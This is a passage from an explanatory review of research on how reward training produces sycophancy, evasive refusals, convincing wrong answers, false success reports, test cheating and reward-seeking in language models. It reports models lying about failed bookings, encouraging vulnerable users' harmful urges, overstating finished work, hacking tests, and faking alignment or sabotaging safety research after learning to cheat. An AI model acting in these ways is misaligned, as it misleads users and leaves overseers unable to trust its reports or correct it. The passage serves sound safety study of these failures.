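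OpenAI's account does not meet the intervention test, because the rollback removed every change at once. It shows that the update caused the problem, but not which part did. Retraining with everything except the thumbs signal would have answered that question, but OpenAI reports no such run. It describes its diagnosis as an "early assessment". A note in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) says the GPT-5 system card documents a reward signal aimed at sycophancy, which would at least show that OpenAI came to address the problem through the reward.

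### Changing the reward and little else

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the intervention test. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote one rubric to emphasize each value and another to suppress it. Its instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony, for example, gave credit for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each rubric.

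After training, the models inappropriately agreed with users an average of 39.9 percent of the time under the emphasizing rubrics and 36.9 percent under the suppressing ones. The rate was higher under the emphasizing rubrics for all 20 values, and the average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000. So a developer can accidentally make a model more sycophantic with a rubric written for an admirable purpose.

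The effect is small, however, even though the researchers chose values that would make it large. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. A judge given no value to promote produced a sycophancy rate of 37.9 percent, so most of the sycophancy in these models did not depend on the judge's rubric. The gap was still widening when training ended, and frontier laboratories train for far longer, but nobody has shown how much wider it would get.

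### When the behaviour first appears

If reward training creates sycophancy, models should show little of it beforehand. Yao and colleagues examined 13 open checkpoints from five model families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to find the training stage at which sycophancy appears. A base model has only learned to predict text. Usually, supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, and preference optimization then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the families with published intermediate checkpoints, that last step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

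Counting how often a model changes its answer can mislead, because a model may resist a suggestion only because it was very sure to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option directly. For a question that the model answers correctly by itself,

gap = ln p(model's answer) − ln p(suggested wrong answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

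The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push toward it is at least as large as the original answer's lead. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5, though the influence is the same in both cases.

They found two behaviours with different histories. The first is deference to a claim that accompanies the question, such as "I think the answer is B" or a professor's opinion. Every base model already showed it. The base models also ranked sources much as the models later trained from them did, agreeing on the direction of 196 of 200 comparisons. Part of the effect isn't social, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of attributing it to a professor. Later training made models surer of their answers, multiplying the top option's lead by 2 to 20. They therefore changed their answers less often, but were no less open to influence.

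The second behaviour is capitulation, or giving up a correct answer after the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, but the released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong answer, the later checkpoints adopted it on 61 to 100 percent of questions, compared with only 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question.

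Capitulation therefore comes from post-training, but not necessarily from preference training. In the Tülu 3 family it was worst after supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced it, whereas in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. The study used a single letter from each answer in two-turn exchanges, so it cannot show how a model that reasons at length would respond.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found similar results on three broader benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under escalating rebuttals. The Perez test measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, with 50 percent as neutral. ELEPHANT measures undue validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

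| Benchmark | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
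| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and three of the four involve OLMo 3. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the Perez test, came in OLMo 3's last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that stage a program checks the answers, and it isn't obvious why this would reward agreement with a user's politics, so the preferences of raters or judges don't readily explain the increase.

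These results are evidence against the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in small open models, but they are compatible with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. If a reward favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the rest, training will increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others, and the average may barely change. A model that already agrees 92 percent of the time also cannot agree much more often. None of the three recipes trains on thumbs ratings from hundreds of millions of users, so their preference stages provide little evidence about a case like GPT-4o.

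Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. In all three families, the preferred answers activated it more than the rejected ones, which indirectly supports the scoring test. But on average the fine-tuning data activated it about as strongly as the preference data, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

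Much of that fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had gone through preference training, so a small model may learn sycophancy by imitating a larger model that learned it from its reward. Exploitation of one laboratory's reward would then affect another laboratory's users, and the second laboratory might not remove the behaviour by changing its own reward. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences from outside these recipes, and it activated the direction less than either kind of training data did. This is consistent with learning by imitation, but the examples that activated the direction most were also full of words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone.

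## Evasion, overselling and deception in released models

Users can at least see flattery. Omissions and false reports are harder to notice, because the user would need to know what the model left out or what it actually did. They are also harder to study. Experiments that control the reward mostly use small research models, and outsiders who describe the behaviour of released models usually cannot see the reward.

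### Evasive answers

Anthropic trained experimental assistants on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

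The crowdworkers had understandably rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, since "I don't know" is harmless. But the model became evasive more broadly, avoiding questions that were only controversial and staying evasive in later turns. Anthropic concluded that the crowdworkers' choices were the ultimate cause, and set out to train an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests but explain why. The diagnosis is credible because Anthropic had collected the judgments itself, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the reward.

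A learned reward can make a model too compliant as well as too evasive, depending on whose judgments it reflects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained to predict when users of its chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users seldom send hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized appropriate ones. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

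A model can also evade a harmful request by pretending to comply, giving an answer that looks dangerous but is wrong or useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) calls this faking and compares six public checkpoints to test whether preference training encourages it. Checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning faked slightly more often than those from the later preference-training stage (DPO), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Refusal rates did not differ significantly either (p = 0.23). Six checkpoints are too few to rule out a real effect, but the comparison does not support the idea that preference training teaches models to fake or refuse.

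Some developers now track needless refusals directly. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models that play user-created characters, Meta lists false refusals and preachy answers among the faults it monitored. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. These violations include refusals to discuss suitable topics but also faults such as the wrong tone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals.

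### Wrong answers that people accept

If a grader cannot tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, training may reward the model for being convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two tasks on models with about 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program.

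People then judged whether each output was correct. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people 15 minutes to read in full. The ten programmers, mainly computer science and electronics students, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

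The study used three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming. One reading reward came from a model trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward depended on whether the program passed its two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

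| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy unit tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely improved. With the first reward, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

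The reading model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong choices. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness as an intervention test. Accuracy improved, and people accepted wrong outputs much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This would be strong evidence that an ordinary learned reward can teach deception, if the reading experiment were sound.

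In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with that evidence. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens before the model saw it, and GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could mainly make its answers more convincing.

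They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was deliberate, because human evaluation has similar limits. That is a reasonable setting to study, but the original paper did not mention the limitation and presented the training as standard practice.

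In the corrected experiment, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the 28 percent of answers that remained wrong had become more convincing. Some of the change in results may also come from the newer model or the added reasoning, because with both in place, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even when the researchers removed the full story again.

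The programming experiment had less severe flaws. Its code truncated roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward came from unit tests, a programmatic verifier, so this experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people without any learned reward.

### Training on users' approval

In ordinary use, people often rate an assistant without seeing what it did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recreated this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Language models played the users, so the ratings were a learned reward.

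In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the failure. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if the tool had not failed.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to use drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it for encouraging these urges, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

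Training favours this because it earns slightly more reward. Suppose each user gives +1 to the kind of reply they like and −1 to the other kind. Good advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and encouragement for everyone earns −0.96. Encouraging only the 2 percent who like it, and giving everyone else good advice, earns 1.00. That is a gain of only 0.04 over good advice for everyone, all of it from harming the most vulnerable users.

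The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75 percent of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. When GPT-4o-mini screened out problematic conversations before training, the booking model stopped lying about success but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the behaviour, and showed no difference between the trained and original models when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

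Within these simulations, there is strong evidence that training made the models more harmful. Most of the harmful behaviour was rare before training, the reward favoured it, and it became common as training went on. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad replies, so the study cannot show how often real users would reward them.

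Later work tested models trained with similar rewards on real users. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of a Meta model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. Training for all three also rewarded helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users |
|---|---|
| 0 | baseline |
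| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As the weight rose, the model scored lower on helpfulness, and both versions trained for hearts scored lower on safety than the baseline. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. When pushed too far, the model also began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, which may be why farewells scored well. Only about one message in a thousand normally receives a heart, so a 28 percent increase is roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, yet training on this rare reaction still changed the model's general tone.

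This intervention test on a live product links a change in the released model's behaviour to a learned reward. The change is much milder than lying about a booking, but average scores like these could miss harm to a small group of users, as the benchmarks did in the simulations.

*CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta optimized a model against a learned reward past the point that served its own purposes. On user conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On internal conversations, the rate was only 43.7 percent. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Meta blamed overfitting to the reward model and decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65 percent.

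This threshold protects engagement, but not necessarily users. Deception that users enjoy or fail to notice could raise engagement while the win rate stays below the limit. OpenAI's live tests gave similarly false reassurance about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the updated model praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

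### Overselling and unfinished work

More recent models often work alone for long periods and then report what they have done, which gives them more opportunity to mislead. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished.

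In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks instead of waiting for each to finish. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not add the interruptions he had asked for or test the new code. The existing tests still passed because the code they checked had not changed. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had converted the program, its answer was no.

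The report made this evasion hard to see. Greenblatt says the models tend to skip difficult parts when no one can easily check whether they were done. They often admit the omission as soon as he asks directly.

He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat a lot. When he asked a model to merge several attempts at improving a score, it did not mention that one attempt had reached its high score by cheating, though it said so immediately when asked. On some kinds of task, he saw cheating in well over half of attempts.

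Greenblatt says he has not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. But he describes a check that let a model stop only after printing a statement that it had completed a list of steps. The model sometimes printed this statement when it was untrue, which he calls clearly a lie. The apparent conflict may come from how he judges intention, which is hard to establish from a transcript.

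His account draws mostly on his own experience, and he gave the models unusually difficult tasks, often with many agents running unsupervised. He expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with close supervision. He also changed the kind of work he did around the time Opus 4.6 appeared, so the increase in cheating may reflect the tasks more than the model. For some examples, he could not tell whether the model was being misleading or lacked the skill.

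Greenblatt infers the cause from the models' behaviour. He suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and for not reporting that they had skipped them. If he is right and that training used a learned reward, the models were exploiting it. But he did not have access to the training, so his evidence meets none of the three safety tests. It supports the assumption behind those tests, that released models show the behaviour, but does not establish why they do.

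### Developers' own measurements

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Greenblatt quotes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, which describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far "on essentially every dimension we can measure". But he also cites a result showing that the model hacked about 20 percent of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to, about as often as earlier models did.

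Impossible tasks make hacking easy to identify because they have no honest solution, so any apparent success must come from cheating or a faulty test. The right response is to report that the task cannot be done. But the model is also unusually likely to cheat on these tasks, so the 20 percent figure is not an estimate of how often it cheats in everyday use.

A hacking rate is also a poor measure of honesty. Suppose two models each hack 20 percent of impossible tasks, but one discloses 90 percent of its hacks and the other only 10 percent. The first misleads the user on 2 percent of these tasks and the second on 18 percent. Greenblatt's main complaint is about this failure to disclose.

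He gives several reasons to be cautious about the favourable overall assessment. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were also positive, yet he found those models frequently misleading. Developers may also tune their models to the measures they report. And if a model misbehaves mostly near the limit of its ability, its scores on a fixed set of tests will improve as it becomes more capable, even if it behaves just as badly on the harder tasks users now give it. He acknowledges that each model may instead really have been better than the last, with Anthropic starting from a low baseline. His view of Mythos Preview is speculative because he had only public documents.

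Outside evaluators have also found cheating in models from other developers, as METR did in GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the 20 percent rate, their measurements do not show which reward produced the behaviour.

### Separating a learned reward from other causes

A model may give a glowing report on an incomplete task because it lacks skill. It may lose track of its instructions in a long task, or fail to notice that part of its work is missing. The quick admissions that Greenblatt received show that the model could recognize the omission when asked, but not that it had noticed it before. The question may have prompted it to check for the first time. It may also have worked as a hint, since Greenblatt reports that a model asked to look for issues sometimes assumes there must be one. A researcher could control for this by asking the same question about finished tasks and counting how often the model wrongly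 says that it left something out.

Greenblatt almost always sees confident claims of success, and hardly ever an admission that the work may be poor. If the models were merely confused about their progress, they should sometimes report less than they achieved. The pattern points to a bias towards reporting success, though a reward is not necessarily the cause.

Imitation could also make the errors one-sided. People often exaggerate in project updates and applications, and a model trained on such text may do the same. If so, the overselling should be present before reinforcement learning begins. Comparing checkpoints would test this, as it did for faking and sycophancy, provided the earlier model can attempt the same tasks. Imitation does not explain the lies about bookings well, because the model rarely told them before Williams and colleagues trained it on user ratings.

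Programmatic rewards are harder to rule out as a cause. If a unit test checks only part of a task, a model can earn full reward while neglecting the rest. A length penalty or a hard limit on output could teach it to stop early, which fits Greenblatt's observation that Opus 4.5 often finished just before filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Careless work could also arise where training provided no reward at all, and Greenblatt considers the possibility that models are lazy about parts of a task that no program could grade.

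| Possible cause | What a researcher would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The model also fails at the skipped part when given it as a separate task, and its reports are wrong in both directions |
| Imitation of training text | Overselling is as common before reinforcement learning as after it |
| Programmatic reward | Overselling grows in a run that uses only programmatic checks |
| Learned reward | The grader scores an overselling report above an honest one for the same work, and correcting the grader reduces the behaviour |

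Several causes may combine. A model could pick up a mild tendency to exaggerate from human writing, and a learned reward could then amplify it, just as a small preference for agreement can amplify existing sycophancy. In that case, correcting the grader would reduce overselling only to its level before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can usually test for only one of the four causes, lack of skill, by giving a released model the part it skipped as a separate task.

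## Whether a fix for one problem carries over to the other

A developer who finds a model exploiting its reward can shorten the training, use a better judge, choose different tasks or change what is rewarded. The table lists the expected effects of the main remedies.

| Remedy | Capability limit | Residual exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | Avoids the decline but doesn't raise the peak | Prevents habits that appear late, keeps those that appear early |
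| Stronger judge | Raises the peak | Removes the incentive for errors the judge now catches, but makes longer training worthwhile |
| Checkable tasks | Helps only where the skill transfers to open-ended work | Removes the judge's incentives, adds incentives to cheat the check |
| Penalizing known hacks | Raises the peak if those hacks were holding it down | Removes the listed hacks, may favour hidden ones |
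| Training for honesty | Little effect, unless dishonesty was replacing better work | Reduces misleading behaviour if the honesty holds when nobody is grading |

### Remedies aimed at the score

Stopping Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run at its peak would still have left a good deal of exploitation in the model, because the exploitation rate was already high early in training. Stopping early prevents only the habits that have not yet appeared. In CHERRL's healthcare runs, for example, stopping at step 200 would have prevented the self-praise, which appeared late, but not the blessings. Rubric dropout is also an incomplete fix, because it left most of the false credit in place.

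The best evidence that one fix can help with both problems is Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge, which raised the peak and greatly reduced the exploitation rate. But nobody measured whether either model flattered users or misreported its work, and even the strong judge rewarded answers that other judges scored lower when they had no rubric. The peak also came later, so a developer would have reason to train 75 percent longer, and any bad habit the judge doesn't detect would have that much longer to grow, as in the toy model of a partial fix.

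Training on tasks with checkable answers removes the judge that a model might learn to flatter. However, Yin and colleagues' models trained this way were much worse at open-ended tasks than the one trained on chat with a learned reward. The benefit for honesty is also uncertain, because OLMo 3 became more likely to agree with users' opinions during its final stage of training, which used programmatic rewards.

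Developers can also remove particular hacks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of models, describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software but instead found the published repair and copied it, passing the tests without working out the repair from the bug report. Xiaomi added training examples based on such cases, prepared the environments to prevent leaks, and screened and audited for hacks throughout training. Closing this route should help capability, since the reward then depends on repairing the software rather than copying a repair. But removing particular hacks helps users only with those the developer knows about, and the model may switch to a less visible hack, as Williams and colleagues' booking model did.

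### How cheating on tests spread

Removing a hack may improve safety more than the hack's direct harm would suggest, because the habit of cheating can spread. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments where those cheats worked, taken from Anthropic's production training.

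At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the tests had never rewarded. It faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to sabotage safety research.

Ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat-like prompts, fixed only some of the model's misbehavior. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with tools. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. Safety training on more varied prompts was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating in the first place.

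In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with supervised fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misbehave broadly, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. Its misbehaviour nearly vanished on standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate of misbehaviour was about ten times as high but still only 0.41 percent, so the later training had removed most of the problem there too. Mixing the good and bad examples together worked much less well. With insecure code as 20 percent of the mixture, the model passed the standard test but gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time under the coding prompt.

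Anthropic's experiment used programmatic rewards, which limits what it can show about learned rewards. Forcing a test to pass is plainly cheating, and the model may have generalized from breaking a rule. A learned judge that gives slightly too much credit for a disclaimer may never lead the model to do anything it would classify as cheating. The experiment does show that a model can behave well in conversation and badly elsewhere, so developers who test a remedy mainly in conversation could miss bad behaviour that remains.

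### Giving permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that hacking the tests was acceptable. It kept hacking, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to act like a rule-breaker when it cheats against the developer's wishes, but if it has permission to cheat, it is only learning to follow an odd instruction.

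In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this method, called inoculation prompting, in four settings. Models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the desired skill. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole on nearly every attempt while the training prompt hinted at it, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the hint.

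Inoculation may therefore solve much of the safety problem without helping with the capability problem. If every attempt at a task succeeds by cheating, every attempt earns the same reward, and a model trained with an algorithm such as GRPO learns nothing about solving the task. In supervised training, the model can still learn the skill from the examples, so a result from one kind of training may not hold for the other.

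The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for them. The model behaved well on other questions without the prompt. With the prompt restored, it gave misaligned answers to about 12 percent of those questions if it had trained on its own responses, and about 22 percent if it had trained on another model's. In a separate experiment with insecure code, even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made inoculated models misbehave. All these experiments used supervised training, and the problem was usually smaller when a model trained on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning.

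Documents seem to work less well than prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not stop misalignment from spreading when the model learned to hack coding tests.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Training for honesty could make a model honest, or it could teach the model that graders reward honesty. The two outcomes look the same as long as the model believes that an honest answer will score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tries to distinguish them. It defines reward-seeking as conditioning behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model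 answered 4 after a stray note in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is a poor general test, because a capable model may suspect a trick. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, they claimed the reverse. If f is the use of comprehensions, then

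grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and leadership does not) − (rate of f when leadership wants f and the grader does not).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows leadership has a negative gap.

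The opposing preference is essential. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after reading that European law required them, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model could similarly infer that users want whatever the grader rewards, and including the opposing preference rules out that explanation.

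The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capability-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They tested three coding style choices and set the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. The grader gap against all three, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the rise was not just a result of later checkpoints getting better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and in a test about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other evaluations the researchers examined closely.

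The promise test shows the same trend in honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but finishing the task turns out to require it. For this test, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while leadership demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
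|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint's 87 percent was close to its rate before it saw any documents. The model therefore already broke the promise most of the time, and stopped when it learned to associate honesty with reward from the grader.

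These results raise a concern about any fix that makes longer training worthwhile. If reward-seeking grows with training, a better judge could raise peak capability but also produce a model whose honesty depends more on being graded. Stopping early would limit the growth in reward-seeking, but the model would also miss whatever skill the rest of the run would have added.

Removing hacks might help with both problems. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tests until they cheated by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. However, a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out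 that a model can hack out of narrow habit without thinking about its grader, and can seek reward without hacking.

### Passing an honesty test for the wrong reason

A reward-seeking model passes an honesty test whenever it believes that the grader rewards honesty. Suppose the late checkpoint believed this during tests but believed that ordinary work rewards completion. If it then behaved like the two fine-tuned copies, it would break its promise in 9 percent of tests and 87 percent of real tasks, so the test would badly understate how often it breaks its promise in ordinary work.

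More honesty training might not remove the problem. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants already gets a high score, so training creates no pressure to change its motive. If it guesses wrongly, the correction may teach it only what to do when it recognizes a similar test. Models can also recognize tests of reward-seeking itself. When GPT-5.5 was shown a conflict between grader and user, it treated this as a test and wrote the code the user wanted, though this is one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an illustration.

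These results don't show that released models break promises at similar rates. The study used o3 checkpoints that OpenAI did not release and that had no safety training. Such training could have reduced the tendency or changed when it appears. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents also described situations much like the promise test.

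Readers who discussed the study publicly also argued that OpenAI's leadership would be unlikely to hold strong views about quotation marks, so its supposed preferences may have been easy to ignore. They added that the missing safety training is what might make a model favour its developer, and that the study measured behaviour without looking for the internal mechanism. The first objection applies less to the honesty results, since a company's leadership could well prefer honesty.

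The method also has trouble measuring absolute levels. When the researchers deliberately trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users, it still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They suspect that this training was too weak, but the documents about graders may also have been more persuasive than the others. A difference in persuasiveness would affect the trend less, because the researchers gave every checkpoint the same documents. If synthetic documents change beliefs only shallowly, as the title of *Shallow Beliefs* suggests, the measured gaps could also be too small.

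Some evidence comes from released models, but it concerns milder behaviour. The 33-point gap for the original gpt-oss-120b was on a harmless matter of style, and Kimi K2.5 barely favoured the grader. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represented its grader internally during training and that suppressing this representation changed its behaviour, mostly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no severe increase in misconduct.

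### Training for beneficial behaviour

A study that OpenAI published a month earlier gives more reason for hope. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether good behaviour could spread as bad behaviour had in Anthropic's experiment. They wrote synthetic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. They trained one model on a mix of 5 percent synthetic conversations and 95 percent ordinary reinforcement learning data. They trained a baseline on only the ordinary data, with the same starting point and compute.

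The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. As a stricter test of transfer, the researchers trained another model whose 5 percent consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding hacks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent.

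Another control model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. This is strong evidence that the reward, not the conversations alone, produced the change.

The training didn't reduce capability on the tests Jagadeesh and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and the score on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. Scores also rose on HealthBench, which is closer to the open-ended skill that the capability claim concerns. This is the best evidence that a remedy for dishonesty can help with capability too. It does not show that exploitation had been limiting the baseline, because the researchers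 did not track whether the baseline's open-ended quality had peaked.

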